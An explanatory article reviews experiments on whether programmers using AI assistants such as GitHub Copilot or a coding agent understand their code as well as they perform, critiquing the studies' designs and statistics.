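# Passing more tests without understanding the code better: programmers and AI assistants

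## What it means to understand code, and how it is measured

Programmers who use generative AI, software that writes code from a request in ordinary language, tend to pass more tests or meet more requirements in a programming task than programmers who do not. In several experiments they understood the finished code no better, and in some they understood it worse. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), at Oregon State University, named this result the comprehension-performance gap after graduate students passed more tests with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot but did no better on questions about the code. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) cites estimates that developers spend between 30 and 70% of their working time making sense of source code.

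Researchers often measure performance on such a task with automated tests. An automated test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks one required behaviour. For example, a test might enter letters into a program that averages rainfall figures and check that it does not crash. Tests give quick and objective counts, but they cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to test.

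Much professional programming is brownfield work, which means adding to or changing a codebase that other people wrote. "Understanding the code" covers more in a brownfield task than in a greenfield task, which starts from nothing, because the programmer has to understand the existing code as well as the new code that must fit into it.

AI tools differ in how much of the writing they do. Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts them with a keypress. A chat assistant answers a prompt with text and code, which the programmer then copies or adapts. A coding agent edits the programmer's files itself, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) describes the person's remaining role as mainly prompting and reviewing. Readers can't reliably tell from a product's name which of these somebody used. The Copilot users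 at Oregon State, for example, could accept completions, paste code from a chat window or let the tool insert it in place.

### Ten lines that pass every test

Suppose a programmer needs a function that returns the three best scores in a list and fills up with zeros if there are fewer than three. An AI assistant writes this, in Python:

```python
def podium(scores):
    scores = list(scores)
    places = []
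    while scores and len(places) < 3:
        best = max(scores)
        places.append(best)
        scores.remove(best)
    while len(places) < 3:
        places.append(0)
    return places
```

The task comes with three tests, and the code passes all of them. The first checks that the scores 5, 9, 2 and 7 give 9, 7, 5. The second checks that a single score of 4 gives 4, 0, 0. The third checks that an empty list gives 0, 0, 0.

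One could then ask the programmer what would happen if someone deleted the second line. That line copies the list. It appears to do nothing, since it turns a list into a list, and all three tests still pass without it. But the loop below removes each best score from the list it is searching, and without the copy, that is the list the rest of the program uses. The first call still returns 9, 7, 5, but it leaves only the score of 2 in the original list. A second call then returns 2, 0, 0, and the fault shows up far from its cause.

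The programmer here has a working function and can say what it is for, but does not understand its workings well enough to predict what a change would do.

### Mental models

Researchers call that picture a mental model, which is a programmer's internal representation of a program's parts and how they interact. There are two classic accounts of how people build one. In the bottom-up account, the reader groups lines into chunks ("lines 4 to 7 pick out the best scores") and combines these into larger chunks until the purpose of the whole program is clear. In the top-down account, the reader starts with a guess about what the program must contain and looks for cues, called beacons, that confirm it. Someone who sees the name `podium` and a call to `max` could quickly guess the rest. Later theorists combined the two accounts. *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge* (Shaft and Vessey, 1998)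 describes programmers as working more top-down in subject areas they know and more bottom-up in areas they don't, though its data showed this switch in only some programmers.

A top-down reader of `podium` would probably confirm the guess without looking closely at line 2. Somebody who has just prompted an assistant is in much the same position, because they wrote the request and so already know what the code is supposed to do, but don't know how it works until they read it.

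Researchers have not agreed on what counts as understanding code. Wyrich and colleagues found that most experimenters give no clear definition, so whatever they measure ends up serving as the definition. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) adopts an earlier definition of Wyrich's, the "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", and judges understanding relative to what the programmer is trying to do. That seems right for the example, where the programmer understands `podium` well enough to call it once but not well enough to edit it.

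*Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) describes the Block Model, a finer grid that teachers of programming often use. One side runs from a single element of code up to the whole program. The other separates the text of the code, what happens when it runs, and what it is for. For example, the text of line 2 of `podium` is easy to understand, but what happens when the line runs is hard to follow.

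### What each kind of question captures

Wyrich and colleagues reviewed 95 comprehension experiments published between 1979 and 2019. The median experiment had 34 participants, about half of the experiments used only students, and no two had the same design. Six kinds of measure matter for the AI experiments.

| Measure | What one might ask the person who submitted `podium` |
|---|---|
| Recall | Without looking, does your function contain a `for` loop? |
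| Purpose | What are lines 8 and 9 for? |
| Effect of a change | What happens if line 2 goes? |
| Finding errors | Line 4 now reads `<= 3`. (The reader does not know this, and has to spot it.) |
| Extending the code | Make it return the players' names as well. |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand this function, from 1 to 5? |

Recall tests measure whether a person took in the code at all. Seven of the 95 experiments used them, mostly by having people reproduce what they had read. Wyrich and colleagues object that someone can recite code without understanding it, or understand it and forget the exact lines. Balepur and colleagues use an easier version in which people pick out the elements that exist in their own program. Recall is also a problem when comparing AI users with others, because the memory of typing code helps people answer recall questions whether or not they understood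 it.

Purpose questions test understanding at a higher level. Computing teachers call them "explain in plain English" questions, and 22 of the 95 experiments asked for a summary of this kind. Their weakness is that the task description may contain the answer. For example, a participant can explain lines 8 and 9 of `podium` from its requirements alone.

Having people predict the effect of a change comes closest to testing for the fault in the example. Qiao and colleagues asked how the application would behave if someone removed a particular block, and Balepur and colleagues asked how a website would change if someone changed a snippet. An older, related task, working out a program's output, appears in 26 of the 95. If the snippet is on the screen, though, a capable reader can trace it while answering, so the score reflects both what the person understood during the task and how well they read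 code in general.

Oertel and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants to find errors. They planted mutations, small deliberate errors such as a count that is off by one or a plus sign in place of a minus, in code that still compiled. They argue that readers detect errors as they comprehend code, so the number found and the time taken reflect the mental model a reader brings. The task is also the same whether a participant wrote the code, generated it or has never seen it, and it is easy to mark. But planted errors are local. A careful proofreader could catch `<= 3` by comparing the line with the requirements, without knowing why line 2 exists.

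In an extension task, participants change the code they submitted earlier, with less AI help or none. This is the closest task to programmers' professional work. Only three of the 95 experiments had people extend code, and Wyrich and colleagues consider the task unsuitable for measuring comprehension because it also demands problem-solving. The AI experiments are also harder to interpret because participants start from different code. Someone whose assistant produced a complete and tidy program has less to repair before extending it. Balepur and colleagues therefore account for the accuracy of the first version when they analyse the second.

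Asking people to rate their own understanding is easy, but the ratings may be unreliable for a specific piece of code. *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023) summarises a trial by Santos and colleagues in which students answered questions about programs they had written. The students correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the text of the code, but less than 50% of those about what happens when it runs. Their average confidence was good on both.

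None of these measures shows whether a person has learned anything that carries over to other programs. Balepur and colleagues distinguish learning, which concerns general skills, from understanding, which concerns whether people can reason about and work with their own code. A student might understand `podium` completely without learning any new Python, while another might learn from it that a function can alter its caller's list, yet forget `podium` itself within a week.

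Later memory is a separate measure, and it depends on whether people expect a test. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, on cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to make a mental task easier. More offloading was associated with better immediate performance but worse results on a surprise memory test. When participants had to offload but knew the test was coming, the memory loss almost disappeared. This is a good reason to keep a comprehension test secret until the programming is over, as both Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues did. Because they kept it secret, their results describe people who had no particular reason to study the code.

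### Three claims under one word

"Gap" can mean that performance rises with AI while comprehension does not. An experimenter tests this by comparing average scores with and without the tool. The claim that comprehension does not rise is harder to establish, because a real difference may not reach significance in a small experiment.

It can also mean that comprehension falls. That is a stronger claim and needs a measured drop.

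Passing more tests without understanding the code better can also mean decoupling, where how well someone does on the task with AI no longer indicates how well they understand the code. Averages can't show whether this has happened, because it depends on how individuals compare. Suppose four programmers pass 3, 5, 7 and 9 of 13 tests without AI and score 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a comprehension quiz. If an assistant adds four passes to each of them and leaves the quiz scores unchanged, performance rises without comprehension, but the four still rank in the same order on both measures. If the assistant instead brings all four to 13 passes, again with no change in quiz scores, it is no longer possible to tell from the test results who understands the code better.

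In addition to the first claim, Qiao and colleagues assert decoupling, based on a correlation of −0.29 among 15 people, which does not differ significantly from zero. The lack of a correlation is evidence that AI caused decoupling only if there is a correlation when people work without AI.

### Did the two go together before AI?

Qiao and colleagues write that programming ability was historically a reliable proxy for understanding the codebase. They cite two studies, but neither supports a claim that strong.

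*The Role of Cognitive Fit in the Relationship Between Software Comprehension and Modification* (Shaft and Vessey, 2006) measured how well programmers understood code before and after changing it. The 24 participants were professionals who maintained accounting software in COBOL, a business programming language. Each changed two programs of a little over 400 lines, one for payroll and one for monitoring water quality. For each program, they studied the code for 15 minutes and then answered 20 yes-or-no questions without looking at it. They then spent 35 minutes on the change and answered 20 more questions. Shaft and Vessey scored the change in comprehension as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, so going from 60% to 80% correct counts as 50%.

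They theorised that a programmer's mental model centres on what the program is for in a familiar field, and on the order in which its steps run in an unfamiliar one. Half the participants therefore made changes to both programs that required knowledge of what the program was for, and half made changes that required knowledge of the order of its steps. Programmers whose comprehension improved more got further with the change when it matched their mental model, but made less progress when it did not.

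Comprehension and performance were therefore linked, but the direction of the link depended on the task. The time limit may partly explain the reversal, since the marking rewarded progress within 35 minutes and time spent reading left less time for editing. The comprehension score also measures how much people's understanding improved during the change, not how much they understood by the end. Shaft and Vessey cite three earlier studies for their starting observation that maintainers often modify software successfully without fully understanding it.

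The other citation is to *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (Peitek, Bergum and colleagues, 2022). Its 37 participants read up to 32 short Java programs while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. After reading each program, they saw a sample input and chose the correct output from four options. They did not write or change any code. The researchers defined efficacy as the number of correct answers per minute. This is a measure of comprehension, so the experiment cannot show whether comprehension correlates with success at writing software. Years of programming hardly correlated with efficacy (0.15), which is a reason for caution when sorting participants by experience. Participants' ratings of themselves against their peers correlated much more strongly (0.59). People may be better at judging their general ability relative to others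 than their understanding of a particular program.

None of the 95 code comprehension experiments mapped by Wyrich and colleagues examined what understanding code leads to. Nearly all used code that somebody else had written, and only one had participants bring their own. Oertel and colleagues reviewed the same 95 experiments and found none that measured how well people understood code they had produced.

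Better evidence comes from classrooms. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation between students' skill at writing code and their skill at explaining given code in plain English. That research predates AI assistants, and it relates two abilities, so it doesn't show whether a student whose program works understands that program.

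A grading system that only runs tests will pass students who copy templates they only half follow, tinker until something works, or plagiarise. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva proposed that once a program passes, the system should generate questions from the student's own code, such as which functions call themselves or how many times the loop on a given line will run. They had no data yet when they made the proposal.

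*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) reports on an online course for working adults in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In the first exercise, students wrote a function that joins the name of a musical note to its pitch, then answered three questions about it. About a third of the 82 who answered got at least one question wrong. Of the 71 students whose program passed every test, 19 (more than a quarter) could not say where the function's input values came from, compared with 8 of the 11 whose program failed a test. Passing the tests was therefore associated with understanding the code but did not guarantee it. Correct answers also correlated more strongly with later success in the course than a correct program alone did.

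The 2023 follow-up by Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen used spring 2021 data from 291 more advanced students, engineers who had already passed a Python course. Each student wrote a program to average rainfall figures and then answered two or three multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers kept the questions simple, but 27% of the students got at least one wrong. Twenty-one students mistook one of Python's built-in functions for a variable in their own program. Students did best on the question about the purpose of a line, which 96% got right, while 85% correctly identified where the program can jump from when an error occurs. Those who missed either of these two questions earned fewer points over the course, although only ten students missed the one about purpose.

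In this group, failing a test was a poor sign of failing to understand, since all thirteen students whose programs never passed every test named their variables correctly. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and everyone could resubmit up to nine times with teaching assistants on hand, which makes a passing program weaker evidence of understanding. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (Obermüller, 2025) reports a result closer to the 2020 one among much younger learners. In a group of 34 ninth graders using Scratch, a language in which children snap blocks together, the ability to answer questions about their own programs was related to their overall performance.

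The link between performance and comprehension that AI is supposed to have broken was therefore already weak, at least among students, and nobody seems to have measured it well among professionals working on their own code. To show that AI weakens the link, an experimenter needs to compare the correlation between performance and comprehension in people working with AI and in people working without it, using the same kind of task and the same questions.

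## The Oregon State experiments with GitHub Copilot

Some members of the Oregon State group began by testing how much faster students work with GitHub Copilot. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) asked ten undergraduates to add features to a web application they had never seen, first without Copilot and then with it. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but some said in interviews that they did not understand how or why its suggestions worked. The experiment did not test comprehension, so it could not confirm this. Qiao and colleagues then gave the same tasks to graduate students and added a quiz about the code.

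### The application and the two features

The application has 3,818 lines of code, which is small by professional standards. About half of it is JavaScript, the language that makes web pages respond to the user, and most of the rest is HTML, which lays out the page. Users can log in, change their settings, and create, update or delete data. The browser stores all the data on the user's computer, so students did not have to work with a separate server or database.

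Each participant worked on two features. "Add Distance" puts a distance field on a form, with a choice of miles or kilometres, and "Add Picture" lets users choose a profile picture. Each feature consists of three tasks in a fixed order, with 13 automated tests in all.

| | Add Distance | Add Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Build the form (4 tests) | A distance field and buttons for the unit | A picture selector with a preview |
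| Make it respond (4 tests) | Convert between miles and kilometres | Switch between the default and a custom picture |
| Save the data (5 tests) | Store the distance in feet | Store the picture as text |
| Lines of code in a correct solution | 80 | 71 |
| Variables | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a user enters 5 miles and then switches to kilometres. The field should change to about 8.05. When the user saves the form, the application should store 26,400, because it keeps every distance in feet. A student can pass tests for this with code from an assistant and still not know which part of the application saves the distance.

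Each student built one feature without Copilot and the other with it, so the two features had to be similar. Shihab and colleagues had tried a search bar and a sorting function with 13 pilot participants, but dropped this pair because the two differed too much in complexity and scope. The researchers also varied which feature came first, so that any remaining difference in difficulty would roughly cancel out.

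The task sheets listed each requirement (the distance field, for instance, had to appear centred below the score field), named the files to edit and explained where the application keeps its data. Students could run the tests whenever they liked, and they had finished a task once all its tests passed. This setup makes the marking fair, but it removes much of the searching that brownfield work usually involves. Students could also paste the requirements straight into a Copilot prompt.

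### Results from the undergraduates

Shihab and colleagues recruited third- and fourth-year students who had earned an A or A− in a web development course and had built a web project outside the course. They wanted people with little or no experience with AI assistants, and eight of the ten had never used Copilot. Each student joined a two-hour video call, spent 15 minutes on a tutorial and then had up to 30 minutes for each feature, not counting time spent reading the instructions.

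Every student completed the first task, building the form, in both conditions. It took an average of 21 minutes without Copilot and 14 minutes with it, which is 35% less time (p = 0.04). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions did not differ. Students passed an average of 4.2 tests without Copilot and 6.3 with it (p = 0.01), which the researchers describe as 50% more progress.

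Those percentages are accurate but could mislead readers about how far students got. The 35% applies only to the first of three tasks, and the 50% amounts to about two extra tests out of 13. Without Copilot, the average student passed about as many tests as the form had and had little time for anything else. With Copilot, the average student got about halfway through the second task. Because of the time limit, the number of tests passed largely measures speed, and a slower student might have passed the rest with another hour.

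In the interviews, one of the students who passed the most tests doubted that Copilot had helped with understanding, since "it just kind of gave me the answer." Another thought that somebody who doesn't understand the codebase might be slightly better off without Copilot, because they would think more about where things need to go. But two others said that Copilot made it easier to find the place to edit or to get to know the codebase. One student said that Copilot "forces you to kind of read the code" but also that "it's not your own logic".

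These remarks are a good reason to measure comprehension, but they can't replace measuring it. There were only ten students, their opinions differed, and self-ratings can be unreliable. A student may also find code unfamiliar because an assistant wrote it, yet be able to explain it well.

### Adding a comprehension quiz

Qiao and colleagues kept the same application, the two features, the 13 tests for each and the 30 minutes per condition. Their participants were computer science graduate students at a single university. They recorded their own screens and thought aloud for about two and a half hours, with nobody watching live, while a code editor extension enforced the task order and time limits.

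The researchers measured comprehension right after participants finished programming, with eight questions in five categories. The examples below illustrate each category using the distance feature, but they are not the questions participants saw.

- **System objective:** What is this part of the application for?
- **Implementation:** Which files and functions have to change so that the form saves a distance?
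- **Bug:** A saved distance comes back in the wrong unit. Where would you look for the fault?
- **Reverse engineering:** What would happen if someone removed the line that converts miles to feet?
- **Open-ended:** Describe in your own words how a distance gets from the form into storage.

Implementation questions are about what a programmer has to modify and where. Reverse engineering questions are about how existing code works and what would happen if some of it were removed, such as the question about deleting line 2 of `podium`.

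The first version of Qiao and colleagues' results, published in November 2025, had 18 participants, and the latest revision has 15.

| Average score | November 2025 (18 people) | Latest revision (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed without Copilot | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Tests passed with Copilot | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Quiz score without Copilot | 7.9 | 7.86 |
| Quiz score with Copilot | 7.2 | 7.27 |
| p-value for the quiz difference | 0.42 | 0.59 |

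The averages hardly changed between versions. In both, participants passed about three more tests with Copilot, a statistically significant improvement, and scored slightly lower on the quiz, a difference that was not significant.

The first version gives the maximum quiz score as 13, but the points for the quiz's categories add up to 15. The average score without Copilot, 7.86, is therefore about 52% rather than the 61% given in the first version, and the average with Copilot is about 48%. The correction does not affect the comparison between conditions, since both scores have the same maximum. But participants earned only about half of the available points in either condition, even though they had just spent half an hour working in the code.

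Quiz scores in the Copilot condition ranged from 2 to almost 12, so the lack of a difference is not simply due to everyone scoring near the top or the bottom. But eight questions can't cover much of an application, and some categories had only one. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a short quiz may miss part of what participants understood.

### What a p-value of 0.59 leaves open

A p-value of 0.59 means a difference of this size would be unsurprising if Copilot had no effect. But with only 15 people whose scores vary this much, the test could easily miss a real change.

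A confidence interval shows how large that change might be by giving the range of average differences reasonably compatible with the data. Its width depends on how strongly participants' two quiz scores are correlated, because a stronger correlation cancels out more of the variation between people. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −2.3 to +1.1 points. Copilot users might therefore have lost more than a quarter of their average score or gained about a seventh. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the interval would be wider, from about −3.0 to +1.8 points.

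Under the same assumption, an experiment of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points or more, which is almost a third of the average score. It would probably miss a loss of one or two points, which could matter to a teacher or an employer.

To show that comprehension stayed the same, researchers would have to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it. If they chose one point in either direction, they would need around 80 participants, even if Copilot truly made no difference.

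The data do support the more limited claim that comprehension did not keep pace with performance. Tests passed rose from 32% to 55% of the maximum, a gain of 23 percentage points. The upper bound on the gain in quiz scores was 7 percentage points in the narrower interval and 12 in the wider one. The two scales measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but an equally large improvement in understanding would be hard to reconcile with these results.

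The same result can also be described more favourably to Copilot. Participants got further with the feature within the same time limit when they used the tool, with no detectable loss of understanding. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants the feature finished, but probably not a teacher, because the exercise is meant to teach students how to work with the code, and finishing more of it did not help them do that. The averages are also consistent with a moderate loss of understanding.

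### Everyone worked without Copilot first

In both experiments, all participants worked without Copilot first and then with it. Shihab and colleagues chose this order because they wanted to see how students first performed without influence from AI. But this means the effect of Copilot can't be separated from the effect of doing the exercise a second time.

By the time participants opened Copilot, they had already spent up to half an hour adding a similar feature to the same application. They knew the layout of the code, how the tests worked and perhaps how the application saved its data. That practice may account for some of the extra tests they passed with Copilot. Varying which feature came first doesn't remove this effect, because participants had the practice whichever feature they added second.

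The effect on comprehension is less clear. In an earlier version of the paper, Qiao and colleagues argued that scores should have risen on the second quiz because participants had spent longer with the codebase by then. The scores did not rise, so the order seemed to make the result more worrying for Copilot. Participants also had a reason to pay more attention to the code the second time, since they had already answered one quiz and could expect another.

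That argument works only if familiarity was the main effect of the order. The session was long, and tired participants may have read less carefully or written shorter answers in the second half. If familiarity added one point to the later quiz score and fatigue had no effect, the observed drop of 0.6 points would mean that Copilot lowered the score by 1.6 points. If fatigue instead took away one point and familiarity had no effect, Copilot would have raised the score by 0.4. Both cases would produce the same averages. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in the latest revision that the direction of the bias is uncertain.

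A better design would have half of the participants start with Copilot, although they may learn things from it that they then use without it. The researchers could also add a group who work without Copilot both times. That group's improvement between the first and second feature would show how much practice and fatigue contribute, and the researchers could compare it with the improvement of those who switched to Copilot.

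### Did test results stop indicating understanding?

In an earlier version of their paper, Qiao and colleagues went beyond the average scores and wrote that generative AI "fundamentally decouples" performance from comprehension in programming education.

In the first version, the rank correlation between tests passed and quiz score was 0.35 without Copilot and −0.25 with it. A rank correlation compares the order of people on one measure with their order on another, and runs from −1 to +1. People who passed more tests therefore tended to understand somewhat more when they worked without Copilot, and somewhat less when they worked with it. This change is what one would expect if Copilot had decoupled passing tests from understanding the code.

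However, neither correlation differs significantly from zero. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with true values from about −0.14 to 0.70, and one of −0.25 with values from about −0.64 to 0.25. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the two measures may have been equally weakly correlated in both conditions.

Decoupling is a claim about the difference between the two correlations, so testing each one against zero is not enough. A rough test of the difference, which treats the correlations as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.09. They are not independent, because the same 18 people produced both. If those who did well in one half also tended to do well in the other, a proper test would probably give a somewhat lower value, but calculating it would require the individual scores. The result is suggestive but too weak to establish that Copilot changed the relationship.

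If the true correlations were 0.35 and −0.25, researchers would need about 44 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to vary the order of the conditions, because tired people give less consistent answers, which can weaken a correlation whether or not they are using AI.

The correlation of 0.35 is itself rather low. Even if it is accurate, test results accounted for only about 12% of the variation in people's quiz ranks when they worked without Copilot. That would make test results a poor guide to understanding even without Copilot, much as they were in the online courses that Lehtinen and colleagues studied.

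In the latest revision, Qiao and colleagues instead examined whether the people whose test results improved most with Copilot also improved most in comprehension. They found no significant association, but this does not test decoupling either. Suppose four programmers pass 3, 5, 7 and 9 tests without AI and score 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the quiz. With AI, they pass 8, 9, 12 and 13 tests and score 4, 6, 9 and 11. Their gains in tests (5, 4, 5 and 4) have no correlation with their gains on the quiz (0, 0, 1 and 1). Yet the programmers who pass more tests with AI still score higher on the quiz.

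The overall correlation of −0.29 that Qiao and colleagues offered as evidence of decoupling is also imprecise, because with only 15 people it is compatible with true values from about −0.70 to 0.26. In the latest revision, they warn that a nonsignificant correlation is not evidence that performance and comprehension are independent. They still conclude that finishing a task does not reliably indicate comprehension. This weaker claim is easier to accept because it could be true even if AI had changed nothing.

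### Where to edit, and how the code works

Qiao and colleagues also compared gains in tests with gains in each category of the quiz.

| Category | Correlation with gain in tests passed | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|
| System objective | −0.22 | 0.43 |
| Implementation | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Bug | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Reverse engineering | −0.57 | 0.026 |
| Open-ended | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Participants whose number of passed tests rose more with Copilot tended to improve more at identifying what to modify and where, but less at understanding how the code works and what would happen if part of it were removed. Before the latest revision, Qiao and colleagues called the correlation for reverse engineering significant and described a trade-off in which participants left the detailed logic to Copilot.

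Someone can paste the requirements into Copilot and get back some code, perhaps with an indication of where to put it. After placing the code, they know which file handles the form, but they have not had to work out how the function there works, because the feature already passes the tests.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the original p-value suggests. If researchers test five independent correlations and none of them is real, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Qiao and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which raises p-values to account for the number of tests. It raised the p-value for reverse engineering from 0.026 to about 0.30. None of the five correlations is significant after the correction, and the latest revision of the paper describes them as exploratory.

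A participant's gain in tests could also be large either because they did very well with Copilot or because they did very badly without it. Suppose two people each pass 10 tests with Copilot, one after passing 8 without it and the other after passing 2. The second person's gain is much larger, but this may have more to do with their weak start than with how they used the tool. If weaker programmers gained the most tests and also found unfamiliar logic hardest to follow, a negative correlation would appear even if Copilot did not reduce anybody's understanding.

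The quiz was also too short for firm conclusions about the categories. Reverse engineering was worth only four points, so the 6.67% lower average score with Copilot amounts to about a quarter of a point at most. A correct answer to an implementation question does not show how the participant learned it. They might have found the location by exploring the codebase or read it in Copilot's reply. In the undergraduate experiment, they could also have read it on the task sheet.

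### What the graduate students said

Participants' comments suggest how someone could pass tests without learning much about the code. One graduate student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 points on the quiz, well below the average. The student described "copy and pasting the first solution it gave", which turned out to be correct. Another passed 8 tests, scored 4.5 points and said they were faster but not "fully engaged with the code". A third passed 9 tests but earned no points on reverse engineering.

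These cases show that someone can succeed at the task and understand little of the code. They do not show how common this is, because Qiao and colleagues picked them to illustrate the pattern. The comments from people working without Copilot also do not show that they understood more. One student who passed 7 tests without it said that it was difficult to figure everything out and that one had to "go through files properly", but that effort may not have led to understanding.

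In the final survey, 10 of the 15 participants said that Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase better. Some found its answers too narrow because they explained a particular snippet but not how it fitted into the application. But most had used Copilot to generate code, and one pointed out that it might have helped more if they had used it differently. Nobody had told participants to try to understand the code. The experiment therefore measures how much people pick up when their goal is to finish, and provides little evidence about what Copilot can do for someone who asks it for explanations. Even without such an instruction, participants with higher quiz scores moved more often between writing code and inspecting it.

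The setting limits how far the results apply to professional work. All the participants were students at one university, the changes affected a small part of a small application, and the requirements were unusually explicit. A professional with a vague request and a large codebase may have to understand more before writing a useful prompt. But they may also rely more on the assistant because there is too much code to read.

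Copilot has also changed since the undergraduate experiment, which ran from June to November 2024. During the experiment, one of the ten students received an update that could insert code from the chat directly into the project, and used this feature for 40% of the time they spent writing code. Copilot now has an agent mode. In an experiment in *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), developers adding to existing code finished 62% faster with agent mode than with chat mode, although their code was not significantly more correct. With an agent, students may not need to open the file at all, whereas those who copied an answer from the chat still had to find the right place to paste it.

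## A coding agent against a chatbot: students building a web game

Balepur and colleagues tested how an AI tool that edits the files itself affects understanding. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools and had them build a small browser game. Each student built the game only once, so the order of conditions can't explain a difference between the groups, though it might have at Oregon State.

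One group of students used a coding agent, and the other used a chatbot that answered questions about syntax but would not write the game. The researchers gave both groups AI partly because participants in studies that forbid it often use ChatGPT anyway. The experiment therefore can't show how well either group would have understood the code without AI.

### The game and the two tools

The game, "zic-zac-zoe", is tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn, and the first to fill a row or column wins. The page must be centred, with a line of text showing whose turn it is and how the game ended. Students received starter files in HTML, JavaScript and CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance. They had up to 50 minutes and could submit early. The task is closer to greenfield work than the Oregon State exercise, because there was little existing code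 to learn.

Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is much weaker than the models behind today's agents. When a student made a request, the agent proposed edits to the files and showed them as a diff, a view of the lines added and removed, which the student could accept or reject. Each edit came with a summary of at most two sentences.

The chatbot had no access to the student's files. Its instructions were to refuse requests for game logic, to refuse to debug pasted code and to keep any example very short. (The limit is five lines in the paper's main text but three in the instructions in its appendix.) A student who asked how to centre something in CSS would get a generic line or two and have to work out where it belonged. An ordinary chat assistant would write the whole function for the student to paste, as Copilot's chat did at Oregon State, so the results for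 this chatbot probably don't carry over to ChatGPT as most people use it.

The researchers recruited 59 students at two US colleges, about half of them master's students, and dropped five who failed attention checks, leaving 27 in each group. On average, the students had been coding for more than five years and using AI to code for 16 months. Before the task, they answered 12 multiple-choice questions about web development from LinkedIn's skill quizzes, which gave each student a background score.

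Balepur and colleagues measured initial accuracy as the share of 15 rules that a game met, and did not show students the rules. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the games. To check its marking, two of the researchers marked 20 games by hand. They agreed with each other on 98% of the rules, and Gemini's marks almost matched one researcher's, with a kappa of 0.96. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

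### Questions generated from each student's code

Because every program was different, Balepur and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, write 12 questions about each student's code straight after submission. The questions covered the three languages equally. Students answered them without seeing their code, apart from any snippet in the question.

Six questions tested recall. In three, students picked out the names that existed in their own code from a list that also included invented ones. If the code contained a function called `playTurn`, for example, the list might also include `endTurn`. In the other three, students saw two snippets that did the same job and had to say which was theirs. One version might go through the board by row and column, and the other through a single list of 25 squares.

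The other six questions tested reasoning, and for these the model filled in templates the researchers had written. Three were about the purpose of a piece of code, such as the function that draws the board. Three were about the effect of a change. For example, if the line of text showing whose turn it is has the ID `status`, and someone changes only that ID to `game-status`, the text would never update because the JavaScript would still use the old ID.

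Generated questions can be wrong, or their wording can give away the answer. In a pilot, two students answered 12 of the recall questions without seeing the code and got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the main experiment, the researchers checked whether the real function names and CSS selectors were in each student's code and the invented ones were not. This held for 99% of the chatbot group's questions and 100% of the agent group's. They also reviewed 50 of the chatbot group's reasoning questions by hand and found that two were about the wrong function.

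These checks make it unlikely that faulty questions produced the results, but the two groups' questions still differed in what they covered. The system skipped any part of the game that a student had not attempted, and chatbot users completed less of the game, so some of them may have been asked only about the parts they had completed. Agent users also had more code to remember, an average of 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83 for chatbot users. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how many rules each game met, agent users still scored significantly lower.

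### Which kinds of understanding differed

Agent users met more of the 15 rules and submitted their games sooner than chatbot users. They scored worse on the quiz, with about 67% against 84% when the four question types count equally. The overall difference has a p-value below 0.002 and a Cohen's d above 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

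| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users | p-value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out names in one's own code | 70% | 79% | 0.035 | 0.59 |
| Recognising one's own snippet | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 | 1.87 |
| Purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Effect of a change | 74% | 75% | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The largest difference was in how well students recognised their own code. Agent users had to choose between a snippet they had submitted minutes earlier and an imitation. Their 59% accuracy was barely better than guessing, which would be right about half the time.

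However, students could also do well on this recall test simply because they had typed the code. The purpose questions are better evidence of a loss of understanding. They showed the snippet, so students did not have to remember it, and agent users still scored 23 percentage points lower than chatbot users. Some of this gap may reflect recent practice. One template asked how a CSS selector determines which elements a style applies to, which anyone who knows CSS can answer about any website. Chatbot users had just spent most of an hour writing such code and asking about its syntax, so they may have become better at reading CSS in general. Balepur and colleagues would count that as learning, which they distinguish from understanding one's own program.

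The two groups scored almost the same on questions about the effect of a change, which most resemble the question about deleting line 2 of `podium`. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved without knowing the code. The scores give little support to the first explanation, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong and chatbot users found these questions harder than the ones about purpose.

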